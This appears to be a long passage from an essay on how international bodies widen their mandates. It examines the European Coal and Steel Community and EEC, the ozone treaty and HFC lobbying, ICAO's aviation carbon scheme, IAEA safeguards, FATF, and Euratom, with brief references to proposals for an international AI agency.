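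The last step in the argument, from pressure to a broader mandate, is the weakest. In the spring of 1955, two foreign ministers made competing proposals. Paul-Henri Spaak of Belgium, with Monnet's support, proposed extending the Coal and Steel Community's approach to transport, energy and atomic power. These sectors were closely related to coal and steel, as neofunctionalists would expect. Jan Willem Beyen of the Netherlands proposed a general common market, which he had been promoting since 1952, when the Community had barely opened. Lynch points out in *Towards Common Market* that the French government at first supported neither proposal. The six governments eventually created both a common market and an atomic energy body, but the common market was by far the larger part of the result, and it owed little to any gap that coal and steel officials had discovered.

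Moravcsik argues that governments were serving economic interests that already existed, such as those of West German manufacturers who wanted export markets and French farmers who wanted buyers for their surpluses. Wallace, Caporaso and colleagues (1999), in *Review section symposium*, describe his book *The Choice for Europe* as depicting calculating statecraft by a few key governments. The historian Alan Milward reached a similar conclusion from national archives. Van der Harst (2008) recalls that Milward denied that pressure from supranational organisations and transnational lobbies had been indispensable. According to the European Parliament's summary of his book *The European Rescue of the Nation State*, Milward thought integration helped governments win re-election because it let them offer something to farmers, workers and the lower middle class. In Belgium, for instance, it softened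 the closure of coal mines. Domestic groups matter a great deal in this account, but as voters whom national governments were already trying to please before 1951.

Shaev disagrees with Moravcsik and Milward too. He credits the French prime minister Guy Mollet, a Socialist who took office in January 1956 and pursued the common market when much of the French establishment still resisted it. That November, Mollet and Adenauer agreed on retraining funds, an investment bank, equal pay for women and a more flexible timetable, which eased enough French fears for the common market to go ahead. Mollet also badly needed a foreign policy success after the Suez expedition. If Shaev is right, a change of government and some old socialist ideas explain a good deal of the outcome, and neither came from the Coal and Steel Community.

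Supporters did provide votes. The SPD helped Adenauer ratify the EEC treaty in July 1957, when one of his coalition partners opposed it. Adenauer's party won an absolute majority two months later and could then have ratified the treaty alone. But Shaev thinks a delay into 1958 might have killed it, because the French Fourth Republic collapsed that year. The socialists' support may therefore have saved the mandate, although it was not the reason governments wrote it.

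The new mandate wasn't simply bigger either. In his own analysis in April 1957, Monnet acknowledged that the EEC's executive would have narrower powers than the High Authority, over a much wider range of economic activity. Schmitter's scheme calls this combination of growing scope and shrinking authority "muddle-about", though the term poorly describes what the EEC later became. The Coal and Steel Community itself stayed as it was. When demand for coal slumped at the end of the 1950s, ministers would not declare the "manifest crisis" that would have let the High Authority intervene more heavily in the market. The unions were furious, but the ministers did not change their decision.

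### How the ozone treaty grew

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers had used the chemicals for decades to cool refrigerators and propel aerosol sprays. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and have since expanded the treaty a great deal. The table lists the main changes, with the deadlines for developed countries.

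| Year | New substances or tasks | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Five CFCs and three halons, used in fire extinguishers | Halve the CFCs by the end of the 1990s and freeze the halons |
| 1990 | More CFCs, two solvents, and a fund for developing countries | End CFCs by 2000 |
| 1992 | HCFCs, an early substitute for CFCs, and the pesticide methyl bromide | End CFCs by 1996 |
| 1997 | Licences for international trade in the substances | End methyl bromide by 2005 |
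| 2007 | None | End HCFCs about ten years sooner |
| 2016 | HFCs, a later substitute that spares the ozone layer but warms the climate | Cut HFCs by 85% by 2036 |

Governments made these changes by two different procedures. Adding a substance or a task requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. A tighter limit on a substance already in the treaty requires only an adjustment:

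1. Expert panels review the science and the available technology at least every four years.
2. A member country proposes a new limit or an earlier date.
3. The members try to agree unanimously. If they can't, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided that it includes most of the developed countries and most of the developing ones.
4. About six months after formal notice, the new limit binds every member, and no parliament has to vote again.

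In practice the members have relied on consensus. Even so, the procedure makes depth much easier to increase than scope. A firm that wants an earlier deadline has to persuade the officials who attend the meeting, whereas one that wants a new chemical covered has to wait for legislatures around the world to approve the change. The procedure also answers part of the worry about designers who conceal their ambitions, because parliaments could read it before they accepted the treaty.

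The Multilateral Fund, which governments agreed to create in 1990, gave developing countries a reason to join and stay. It covers the extra cost of complying, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory to a different coolant. Richer members replenish the Fund every three years, and a committee with equal numbers from developed and developing countries decides how to spend the money. The Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development's *HFC Primer* (2024) records one successful replenishment in November 2017, at a meeting that also produced a decision on energy efficiency.

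Some of this money pays for national ozone offices in more than 140 developing countries. An ozone office is usually a small unit in the environment ministry that collects data, runs the import licences and prepares projects for the Fund. These offices are close to a perfect example of a constituency created by an international body, since many would not exist without the treaty and their staff depend on it for their salaries. By 2016 they had finished phasing out CFCs and had a date for ending HCFCs, so adding a new family of chemicals to the treaty meant decades of further work for them.

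The offices therefore had a strong reason to want a broader mandate, but it is much harder to show that they changed their governments' positions. India had an ozone office from the early 1990s and still resisted controls on HFCs until about 2015. It objected over the cost of substitutes, who would pay, and whether a climate problem belonged in an ozone treaty. An ozone office is a junior part of a government and would rarely win an argument with a finance ministry by itself.

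### The industry that changed sides

The American firms that made and used CFCs formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy in 1980, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was considering limits on production. SourceWatch's *Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy*, an entry in a campaigning wiki that is hostile to corporate lobbying, credits the chemical company DuPont with starting it. By this account, DuPont suspended its search for alternatives once Ronald Reagan became president, and the alliance was still arguing in 1986 that the science was too uncertain to justify any action. CCAC's *Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy*, a profile on the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's website, describes the founders' motives more favourably, saying that they organised to address ozone depletion.

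The alliance first shifted in September 1986, before there was a protocol, when it accepted the idea of an international limit on the growth of CFC production. British scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole the year before, and a lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American campaign group, had put the EPA on a timetable for deciding on domestic rules. American firms feared limits that would apply to them and not to their European competitors, so they preferred an international rule to a national one. That preference did not come from having benefited from an international body.

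The alliance's later actions are better evidence for policy feedback, because an association founded to keep governments from regulating its members' main product ended up asking them to restrict that product's successor almost everywhere. It changed its name to the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy and came to represent the firms that sold the substitutes. Climate Initiatives Platform's *Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy* lists about 100 member businesses, which together represent more than 95% of American HFC production. In February 2014, according to ACHR News' *Alliance Supports Covering HFCs under Montreal Protocol* (2014), the alliance supported negotiating an amendment to cover HFCs. That September, in the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy's *Alliance Outlines CCAC Action Plan at UN Climate Summit*, it pledged to support policies that would cut global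 HFC emissions by 80% by 2050.

Substitutes for CFCs explain much of this. Before 1987 they were a bad investment, because customers could buy CFCs for less. A limit on CFCs made them scarce and created a market for the substitutes. Once firms had built factories to make substitutes, anyone still selling CFCs was undercutting them. Some firms that had opposed the limit now had a financial interest in its enforcement.

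The same process happened again with HFCs because of patents. By the 2010s, Chinese producers could make the older HFCs cheaply, while DuPont and Honeywell held patents on newer refrigerants, including one for car air conditioners with a tiny fraction of the warming effect. A worldwide limit on HFCs would move customers from products with fierce price competition to patented ones. The Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy described this benefit more diplomatically in *Alliance to Pursue Long-Term Greenhouse Gas Reduction Goal*, arguing that an amended protocol was the most effective way to make low-warming compounds and technologies available.

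Its members also feared uneven rules. IGSD has chapters on companies, countries and regions that acted against HFCs before there was an amendment, so firms already faced different requirements in different places. NRDC's *HFC Phasedown Is Good for the Climate & Good for Business* describes an EPA meeting at which HFC producers and users gave almost unanimous support to ratification. They worried about differing state restrictions if the federal government did nothing, and about losing business to foreign competitors. NRDC also wanted ratification and had good reason to emphasise this, but the companies said much the same when they spoke for themselves. AHRI, the trade association for makers of heating and cooling equipment, told the Senate that American manufacturers strongly supported the amendment, and it listed associations of car makers, chemical companies, appliance makers and equipment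 distributors as fellow supporters.

### Who moved first on HFCs

In October 2016, at Kigali in Rwanda, governments agreed to bring HFCs into the protocol. HFCs had spread largely because the protocol restricted the chemicals they replaced, which was a strong functional reason to regulate them under the same agreement. NRDC's *Phasing Down HFCs* estimates that unchecked growth in HFCs could have added up to half a degree Celsius to global temperatures by the end of the century.

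But industry joined a campaign that others had started. NRDC claims that it and its partners proposed using the protocol for HFCs and built support in the United States, India and China. Micronesia and Mauritius formally proposed this in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico made a joint proposal that September, more than four years before the alliance's announcement. The alliance still asked for the wider mandate before governments granted it, so its support could have helped cause the change.

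The Kyoto Protocol had covered HFCs since 1997, and India and China argued for years that they should stay with the other greenhouse gases under the climate treaties. Supporters of controls took the demand to the ozone treaty because they had a better chance there, a tactic called forum shifting. Controls made little progress under the climate treaties and a lot under the ozone treaty, although the gases and the science were the same. The ozone treaty had a fund, officials in almost every country, and companies ready to sell replacements. But it also let governments deal with HFCs separately from coal and oil, which makes any agreement easier, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the supporters.

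American politics provides a closer test of their influence. Cooling Post's *US industry supporting HFC phase down* reports that the alliance's director, Kevin Fay, told delegates in Bangkok that US industry strongly supported the Kigali amendment, and that his group was working closely with the Trump administration to maintain its support for the protocol. The administration did not send the amendment to the Senate, but in December 2020 Congress passed and Trump signed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which orders the EPA to cut the production and consumption of HFCs by 85% by 2036. When the EPA issued the main rule under the act, five business associations welcomed it in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Industry Associations Applaud EPA's HFC Allocation Rule* (2021) and said it would help American manufacturers stay ahead of foreign rivals.

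The Senate approved the Kigali amendment on 21 September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, above the 64 needed for the two-thirds majority that treaties require. Democrats and their allies held only 50 seats, so at least 19 Republicans voted in favour. Climate treaties seldom get that much support in the Senate, and the most plausible reason this one did is that manufacturers backed it. NRDC's *The United States Finally Joins a Global Climate Treaty* puts the overall commitment at an 80 to 85% cut in HFC production by the late 2040s. The AIM Act already required American firms to make their share of the cuts, so ratification added little to their obligations at home. It also protected their exports, since from 2033 the amendment restricts trade in HFCs with countries that have not joined it.

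Science and American domestic law, rather than a constituency created by the protocol, largely explain the early limits on CFCs. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, nine years before the protocol. In March 1988, a scientific panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was declining over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Less than two weeks later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments moved from halving CFCs to ending them because the damage turned out to be worse than they had thought. A mandate based on the alliance's preferences in 1986 would have been much weaker.

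The reply works less well for HFCs. Governments adopted the Kigali amendment four years before Congress passed the AIM Act, so the domestic law came before US ratification but after the agreement itself. The climate science was also just as clear for carbon dioxide, but governments agreed to nothing as precise for that gas. HFCs differed because their leading producers had alternatives to sell. The protocol was also one source of the science and engineering that changed people's minds, since its panels assessed the evidence and company engineers served on their technical committees.

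The ozone case strongly supports the first three steps: people used the treaty's work, the treaty gave firms and officials a stake in its future, and the firms then lobbied for it to cover more. It moderately supports the fourth. Industry support probably made the Kigali amendment easier to agree on and may well have decided the Senate vote, but campaigners and governments demanded the amendment, and scientists provided the reason for it.

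### Airlines and a single carbon scheme

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that sets technical standards for air travel, such as safety and navigation rules. In October 2016 its members adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA), under which airlines pay for emission cuts elsewhere to make up for growth in their own emissions. Airlines had asked for a global carbon scheme, and adopting one took ICAO beyond the technical standards it was known for.

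They asked because, from January 2012, the European Union included every flight to or from its airports in its carbon market, even foreign airlines' flights that were mostly over an ocean. The United States, China, India and Russia all objected, as did the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. Its director general, Tony Tyler, said that other countries felt they were negotiating with "a gun to their head" (IATA 2012). He thought the only real solution was a global agreement through ICAO, which was already considering four options. He also credited Europe with making governments pay attention.

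In June 2013, IATA's annual meeting in Cape Town voted overwhelmingly to recommend a single global scheme to governments (IATA 2013). The resolution backs a scheme under ICAO "as opposed to a patchwork" of national and regional measures (resolution text, published by IATA). By then the EU had suspended its charge on intercontinental flights until April 2014 to give the ICAO talks a chance (Seed Daily, *Airline industry calls for single emissions standard*). The EU's climate commissioner, Connie Hedegaard, called the resolution a strong message and told governments to match it (Eco-Business, *Airlines seek carbon market to curb post-2020 pollution*).

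The environmental group Transport & Environment was unconvinced by the airlines' call for a global deal. Its *Airlines' call for global emissions deal not convincing* points out that the airlines still opposed the only existing international scheme. Its *Airlines add pressure on governments to reach global aviation deal* suggests that the airlines hoped a global deal would help roll back the European scheme.

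The difference between the schemes made this suspicion reasonable. An airline in the EU's carbon market has to hold permits for all its emissions, although it gets many of them free. Under the kind of scheme IATA wanted, it would pay only for emissions above a baseline from around 2020. To use invented figures, suppose an airline emitted 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in the baseline period and now emits 110,000. If the EU gives it free permits for 80,000 tonnes, it has to buy permits for the other 30,000, which cost €600,000 at €20 a tonne. Under the global scheme it would offset only the 10,000 tonnes of growth, which would cost €50,000 at €5 a tonne. The airline could sincerely lobby for a broader ICAO mandate and save more than nine-tenths of its carbon bill.

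A weak global scheme may still do more for the climate than a strong regional one. Several governments had told their airlines not to comply with the European rules, or had given themselves the power to do so, and the EU might never have collected much from foreign carriers. The airlines also had a legitimate reason to want uniform rules, since a carrier that flies to sixty countries would struggle with many different carbon schemes. These arguments support having a single scheme but don't explain why it should be a weak one.

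The aviation case is mixed evidence for the four steps. Airlines had relied on ICAO's standards for decades, which is probably why they turned to it. However, IATA is about as old as ICAO, no earlier carbon work by ICAO had led the airlines to support carbon limits, and the threat came from a different regulator. There is excellent evidence that the airlines pressed governments, since they voted in public and published the text. ICAO's assembly decided to develop a scheme in the autumn of 2013, a few months after the airlines' vote, and IATA's *Resolution on the Development of a Global Market-Based Measure for International Aviation* (2016) repeated the request before the final decision. In the resolution, IATA, which then represented some 265 airlines, presented the scheme as the last part of a plan that also relied on new technology and better operations and infrastructure. Yet ICAO had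 been working on its options before the 2013 vote, and powerful governments had their own reasons for wanting an alternative to the European scheme. The airlines' support made agreement easier, but governments might well have reached a similar one without it.

The refrigerant makers and the airlines both complained of a patchwork of rules and asked for a single international one. Refrigerant makers had a patented replacement to sell, so a strict limit enlarged their market. Airlines had no affordable replacement for jet fuel in any quantity, so a strict limit only added to their costs, and the most they could gain from uniformity was that their rivals would pay too. A firm's support for uniform international rules is therefore poor evidence of how strong it wants them to be.

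Airlines' interest in a global scheme also depended on what they would face without one. While the EU threatened to charge for intercontinental flights, even a moderately expensive ICAO scheme looked attractive. Each time the EU extended its suspension of the charge, airlines had less reason to accept a demanding scheme. When governments adopted CORSIA in 2016, they allowed countries to stay out of it until 2027.

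## Bodies that grew after crises and state decisions: nuclear inspection and money laundering

Refrigerant makers and airlines asked for wider international mandates before governments agreed to them. Nuclear operators and banks mostly did not, yet governments greatly expanded the mandates of the bodies that deal with them. Nuclear inspection and money laundering control therefore show how much a mandate can widen when the obvious constituency is missing, wants something else, or opposes the expansion.

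### Inspectors with nothing to inspect

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. Under its founding Statute, it helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and carries out checks, known as safeguards, to make sure they don't use it for weapons. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) considers the agency as a model for an AI body.

Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* describes how safeguards grew. Fischer helped negotiate the agency's Statute and then spent more than twenty years as one of its senior officials, and the agency published the book, so he knew the events well but was hardly neutral about them.

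For its first several years the agency had nothing to inspect, Fischer recalls elsewhere, because countries imported nuclear material under American or European controls, or under none. In June 1958 India, with Soviet support, proposed that the agency do without a safeguards division for the time being, but the Board of Governors rejected the proposal by 17 votes to 6. Inspectors carried out their first inspection in 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history *Inspectors for Peace*.

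The IAEA's leaders fought for a larger role and lost. In 1958 the United States was negotiating a nuclear agreement that left EURATOM, the atomic energy body of the six EEC countries, to inspect its own members. Sterling Cole, the IAEA's first director general, telegraphed President Eisenhower to object. The American member of the Board warned that "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". But the State Department cared more about binding West Germany into Western Europe, and Fischer reports that most of the region stayed closed to the agency's inspectors until 1978. Barnett and Finnemore are right that staff often press for a bigger role, but Cole's staff could do little when the United States had another priority.

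The table shows the main changes that followed.

| Year | What inspectors could newly do | Main supporters | Main resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Inspect reactors of up to 100 megawatts of heat | Canada, Japan, United States | India, Soviet Union |
| 1964–68 | Inspect larger reactors, then plants that reprocess spent fuel or make new fuel | United States, Soviet Union | Most of America's nuclear customers, who preferred American inspectors |
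| 1971 | Check all peaceful nuclear material in countries that had renounced nuclear weapons by treaty | United States, Soviet Union, Canada | West Germany and its EURATOM partners, Japan |
| 1997 | Enter any building on a nuclear site, and factories that make certain nuclear equipment | The director general, most of the Board | Several EU governments |

The Soviet Union switched from opposing safeguards to supporting them in June 1963, when its representative told a startled Board that his country had always considered safeguards the agency's most important task. Fischer gives three likely reasons. Relations with the United States had improved after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union regretted having helped China towards a bomb, and above all it feared West Germany's growing nuclear programme. None of these reasons involved pressure from a group that used the agency's services.

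The United States then told its nuclear customers to accept IAEA inspectors in place of American ones. Every customer except Japan objected strenuously, because they were on friendly terms with the Americans and the new inspectors might come from hostile countries. But they still needed American supplies, and many of their agreements were due for amendment, so they gave way. Policy feedback worked against a wider mandate in this case, since customers who had got used to one inspection system defended it against a more international one.

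### A wider mandate with narrower access

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in March 1970, required members without nuclear weapons to put all their peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. Forty-eight countries helped draft the standard terms, known by their document number, INFCIRC/153. They finished in eight months.

West Germany and Japan had large civil nuclear industries and no nuclear weapons, so they expected many inspections that their American, British and Soviet competitors would escape. *Roundtable Review 15-24* (Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues, 2024), a set of reviews of Roehrlich's book, traces industrial countries' early criticism of safeguards to a fear of industrial espionage. According to Fischer, the EURATOM delegations won two important limits in the 1970 talks. Inspectors would check nuclear material but no longer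 the plants and equipment, and on routine visits they would go only to agreed "strategic points" in each plant. The new terms also relied on instruments where possible, an approach that owed much to scientists at the Karlsruhe research centre in West Germany.

Japan failed to win a further limit, under which the agency would have checked only that a government was running its own system of controls. The United States and the Soviet Union insisted that inspectors also take independent measurements.

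West Germany, its EURATOM partners and Japan then refused to ratify the NPT until they knew exactly what inspection would involve. The EURATOM governments wanted EURATOM to apply the safeguards and the IAEA to make only spot checks. Under the compromise, both organisations would inspect, but EURATOM's inspectors would spend more days in each plant. Japan won similar terms, provided it built a national system as good as EURATOM's. The IAEA's negotiators said the reasons for the special terms were purely technical. Fischer calls this "a convenient fiction", because the real purpose was to get West Germany and Japan to ratify.

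The evidence about the companies is thin. Fischer describes government delegations making these arguments, and Buns, writing in Rentetzi and colleagues, wishes Roehrlich had discussed the nuclear industry's role. The West German and Japanese governments were clearly protecting their industries, but it is less clear how hard the companies pushed them to do so.

As a result, safeguards that had covered particular plants and shipments now covered a country's whole civil stock of nuclear material, but inspectors could see less of each plant. The opponents couldn't stop an expansion that both superpowers wanted, but they had a lot of influence over its terms.

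### What Iraq changed

A first shock came in 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device and called it peaceful. Older safeguards agreements banned only "military" uses, which left room for that excuse. The following year the agency's staff proposed that a new agreement with Spain ban nuclear explosives of any kind. Spain's negotiators were reluctant to go first and would accept the ban only in an exchange of letters, but the agency wrote it into later agreements.

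Iraq exposed a much bigger gap. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors went about twice a year to the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, where Iraq had two safeguarded research reactors. The agency based the number of visits on the amount of material in each reactor. Neither held enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb by the agency's standard, but together they did, and Iraq later admitted that it had planned to combine their fuel. The centre also had more than 80 structures besides the reactors, some of which housed central parts of a secret weapons programme. Inspectors could not enter any of these structures on routine visits because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them.

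After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave the agency much wider powers there, and inspectors found three separate efforts to enrich uranium. The limits EURATOM had won in 1970 were part of the problem, but the older rules would hardly have worked better, since they applied only to plants and material that a government had agreed to put under safeguards.

Hans Blix, then the director general, told the Board that to find secret sites, inspectors needed intelligence from governments, access at short notice and the Security Council's support. The Board soon confirmed that the agency could demand a "special inspection" anywhere in a country that had accepted full safeguards. North Korea tested this power almost at once. Laboratory analysis suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted, and American satellite images showed two disguised buildings of the kind used to store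 nuclear waste. Blix demanded access and the Board supported him. In March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

The dispute showed that a special inspection could amount to an accusation. The agency's staff therefore wanted wider access to be routine, and in 1993 they began a reform project called Programme 93+2. In 1995 the Board approved the measures the agency already had the legal authority to take. The others went into an additional protocol, which countries could add to their existing agreements. A committee needed 55 meetings to draft it, and the Board approved it in May 1997.

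EU governments raised objections similar to those of 1970. They worried about commercial secrets, about the legality of letting inspectors into buildings that held no nuclear material, and about rules that left nuclear-armed states alone. The agency promised to protect sensitive information during visits and hoped to inspect ordinary power reactors less often. Inspectors' time in the EU's non-nuclear-weapon states had already fallen, from about 3,000 person-days in 1991 to 1,200 in 1995. Plant closures explain about 700 of that drop, and a 1992 agreement with EURATOM had cut duplicated work. This probably made the protocol easier to accept, but operators had not asked for it. Japan brought the protocol into force in 1999 and the EU's non-nuclear-weapon states in 2004.

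Barnett and Finnemore's theory explains this episode best of those discussed earlier. After safeguards failed, the staff who ran them diagnosed the failure and proposed a remedy that gave them more to do. Cole's staff had tried something similar in 1958 without success, so the crucial difference was probably that governments were now alarmed.

### Members who wanted reactors

The IAEA had a large group of supporters, but they wanted its technical aid rather than its inspections. Poorer and newly independent countries looked to the agency for reactors, isotopes, scientists and fellowships (Toynbee Prize Foundation, 2024). Roehrlich, quoted by Rentetzi and colleagues, calls technical aid the agency's "selling point". Many of these countries thought safeguards were discriminatory, and from the 1970s they formed a bloc that resisted stronger inspection and demanded more technology.

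The members settled this partly through the budget. Compulsory contributions fund safeguards, while voluntary ones fund technical aid. In 1971, when everyone expected the NPT to make inspection much more expensive, they reduced the share of safeguards costs that poorer members paid. A country qualified if its income per person was less than a third of the average among the ten largest contributors. Fischer reports that members froze these reduced payments in 1976 to make rising costs more acceptable. Under a 1995 revision, poorer members would eventually pay about half of what the standard scale required.

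A nuclear research institute that receives equipment and training from the IAEA has good reason to want the agency to survive, so the aid programme created constituencies. But they defended the aid rather than inspection, and richer countries had to pay more to get the governments that benefited to accept safeguards. Roehrlich argues that aid was still essential because it kept countries inside the safeguards system. Akira Kurosaki, one of the reviewers in Rentetzi and colleagues, replies that she doesn't establish what would have happened if the agency had restricted aid. In at least one case, aid gave the agency very little influence over a member. The Board suspended technical aid to North Korea in June 1994, and three days later North Korea announced that it was leaving the agency.

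The Chernobyl accident of 1986 is a useful comparison with Iraq because it was a huge shock in a field where the agency already worked. Fischer thinks it persuaded governments to strengthen the agency's role in nuclear safety. Toshihiro Higuchi, another of the reviewers, concludes from Roehrlich's account that the role hardly changed, because few governments would let the agency review their nuclear power programmes. These judgements are compatible, because governments adopted new treaties but gave the agency no safety inspectors with the right to enter plants. One of the treaties, a 1994 convention, requires each member to keep its safety regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. Powerful governments badly wanted to know whether other countries were building bombs, but they saw the safety of their own reactors as a domestic matter.

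### From drug money to terrorism

The G7 governments set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in Paris in 1989 with an even narrower job, to find ways to stop drug traffickers from laundering their profits. It started with sixteen members, no treaty and a temporary mandate. In 1990 it issued forty recommendations, including that banks should identify their customers, and its members review one another's compliance. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) groups it with ICAO and the IAEA as a body that sets common standards and helps countries apply them consistently.

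In 1996 FATF extended its recommendations from drug money to the proceeds of other serious crimes. This looks like Haas's functional spillover, since a bank clerk who sees unexplained cash can't tell whether it came from heroin or fraud.

Terrorist financing was a less natural addition. Launderers try to make criminal money look legitimate, but terrorists may start with wages or donations. The sums can also be small. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost their organisers only about half a million dollars. Still, the G7 finance ministers turned to FATF within weeks of the attacks. At the end of October, FATF's members met in Washington and adopted eight special recommendations on terrorist financing.

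American banks had not been asking for stricter rules against money laundering. In December 1998, US regulators proposed "know your customer" rules that would have made banks monitor accounts more closely. They withdrew the proposal a few months later, after banks objected and more than 200,000 people sent in comments, nearly all of them hostile. In October 2001, Congress passed strict rules against money laundering as part of the USA PATRIOT Act. Banks had not become noticeably more supportive of regulation in between, so the September 11 attacks explain the new rules much better than any change in the constituency does.

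The later extensions also came mainly from governments. In 2006 the Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran over their nuclear programmes. In 2012 FATF added a recommendation that countries freeze the assets of people and firms on those sanctions lists. In 2019 ministers made FATF's mandate open-ended, after thirty years of temporary ones.

### What the compliance profession changed

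FATF's rules have created a lot of work. Banks employ compliance officers to check customers and report suspicious payments, government financial intelligence units receive those reports, and consultancies advise everyone involved. These groups are strong constituencies in policy feedback terms because so many of their jobs depend on the rules.

Most of the domestic constituencies for anti-money-laundering work came too late to explain the early extensions of FATF's mandate. ACAMS, the main professional association for anti-money-laundering specialists, dates only from 2001. Financial intelligence units are more likely to have played a part. Australia and the United States had them by 1990, units from several countries formed an international association in 1995, and their officials often sit in national delegations to FATF. They may have had some influence on the 1996 extension or on those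 after 2001, since pressure from inside a delegation would leave few public traces. But the best-documented demands for extension came from finance ministers and the Security Council.

The profession did make extensions easier. By October 2001 many large banks had staff who screened customers and a government office that received their reports, so adding terrorist suspects to the search took far less work than building a new system. The profession also makes the rules harder to undo, since a government that dropped them would put trained people out of work. National laws are at least as strong a barrier, though, because American banks would still have to look for terrorist financing if FATF gave it up.

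Compliance departments have also given FATF a power that it lacks on paper. In *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), the political scientist Julia Morse explains how a body that can't fine anybody gets governments to change their laws:

1. FATF publishes a list of countries with weak controls.
2. Banks treat the listing as a warning, and they delay, refuse or charge more for business with those countries.
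3. The higher costs lead the governments to change their laws so that FATF will take them off the list.

Morse finds that countries on the list became more likely to criminalize terrorist financing as FATF requires. Bank staff therefore increased FATF's authority in practice by managing their own risks, without lobbying for a wider mandate. Governments also contributed, because FATF began the current listing system in 2010 after G20 leaders, responding to the financial crisis, asked it to toughen its reviews.

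Charities are a clearer example of an organised group changing FATF's rules. The rules had hurt them, and so had created a constituency that wanted FATF to do less. FATF had described charities as particularly vulnerable to abuse by terrorists, and some banks closed charities' accounts or delayed their transfers. Charities formed a coalition to press for a change, and in 2016 FATF dropped the description and told governments to concentrate on those actually at risk.

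### Does a shock need an existing body?

Supporters of starting with a narrow body can accept all of this and still argue that governments need an existing body through which to respond to a shock. FATF could produce new rules seven weeks after the September 2001 attacks because it already had members, staff and a way of writing recommendations. The IAEA's Statute had allowed it to report violations to the Security Council since the 1950s, and its standard agreements had provided for special inspections since 1971. Fischer notes that the agency had never used a special inspection to look for undeclared sites before the Gulf War. On this view, a narrow body is worth having even if nobody ever lobbies for it.

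The failure of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for a powerful international nuclear body, is probably weaker support for this argument than it seems. The atomic bomb was a greater shock than anything in Iraq, and no international nuclear body existed in 1945, but that absence was probably not the main reason the plan failed. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, reports the view that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. An existing agency would not have removed that suspicion.

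Governments can also create a body quickly when they want one. In April 1991, the Security Council resolution that sent the IAEA into Iraq set up a new commission for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, which no existing agency inspected. In 2001, the Council created a counter-terrorism committee 17 days after the September 11 attacks. A crisis can even threaten an existing body. After the discoveries in Iraq, some critics suggested taking safeguards away from the IAEA.

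The two histories therefore support only part of the reply. An existing body can save time, and it influences what governments do because they use the tools it already has. After September 2001 those tools included bank reports and customer checks, although these are not especially good at detecting small sums of honestly earned money. Even this conclusion rests on two organisations that gained responsibilities after their crises, and bodies that governments bypassed are easy to overlook.

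Constituencies may still help a body survive between crises. Technical aid probably helped the IAEA keep its members for the three decades before Iraq. But FATF survived its first twelve years mostly because finance ministries kept renewing it, so a large outside constituency isn't always necessary. A designer who expects a crisis might do better to write emergency powers into the mandate at the start, when their use seems remote and governments may object less. The protocol came six years after the discoveries in Iraq, whereas the IAEA could demand a special inspection in North Korea under a clause more than twenty years old, though North Korea refused it.

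## Bodies whose supporters did not win a wider mandate

Nuclear inspection and money laundering control expanded although the firms they affected had mostly not asked for it. In other cases, supporters organise and lobby for a wider mandate but don't get one. Sometimes the process stops before any lobbying, because potential supporters find an alternative to the body or already get all they need from it. Knowing where the process stopped is useful because a designer can do something about a shortage of users but very little about a hostile great power.

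### Euratom and its national rivals

In March 1957, the six members of the Coal and Steel Community signed treaties on the same day creating the EEC and Euratom, the latter to develop nuclear power together. Jean Monnet thought Euratom was the more promising of the two. Nuclear power was new and very expensive, so he expected less resistance to a shared programme than to open trade.

Euratom had strong powers on paper. It could run its own laboratories and inspect civil nuclear plants, and it formally owned the enriched uranium and plutonium in them. Its supply agency had the exclusive right to sign contracts for nuclear fuel. But the Euratom treaty has hardly changed, while the EEC has grown into the European Union, with powers over competition, the environment and a currency.

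Euratom's main problem was that its likely users had alternatives. France already had a large atomic energy commission with its own reactor design, and the commission's scientists and engineers depended on the French state. France was also working towards a nuclear bomb, which it tested in 1960. Power companies elsewhere were in no hurry to build reactors, because oil and coal turned out to be cheap. In 1957 three experts had set the six member countries a target of 15,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity within ten years, and they fell far short of it. Companies that wanted reactors could buy American ones. When France proposed a joint plant to enrich uranium, its partners preferred to buy American fuel, so France built a plant by itself.

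The governments also quarrelled over research money, since each wanted its own laboratories and firms to get back roughly what it had paid in. When Euratom's second five-year research programme ended in 1967, they couldn't agree on a third and kept the laboratories going with short-term programmes for several years. In practice, power companies negotiated most of their fuel contracts themselves, and the supply agency signed them. France argued that the agency's exclusive rights had lapsed. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1971 that they were still in force, but the ruling did not make buyers depend on the agency.

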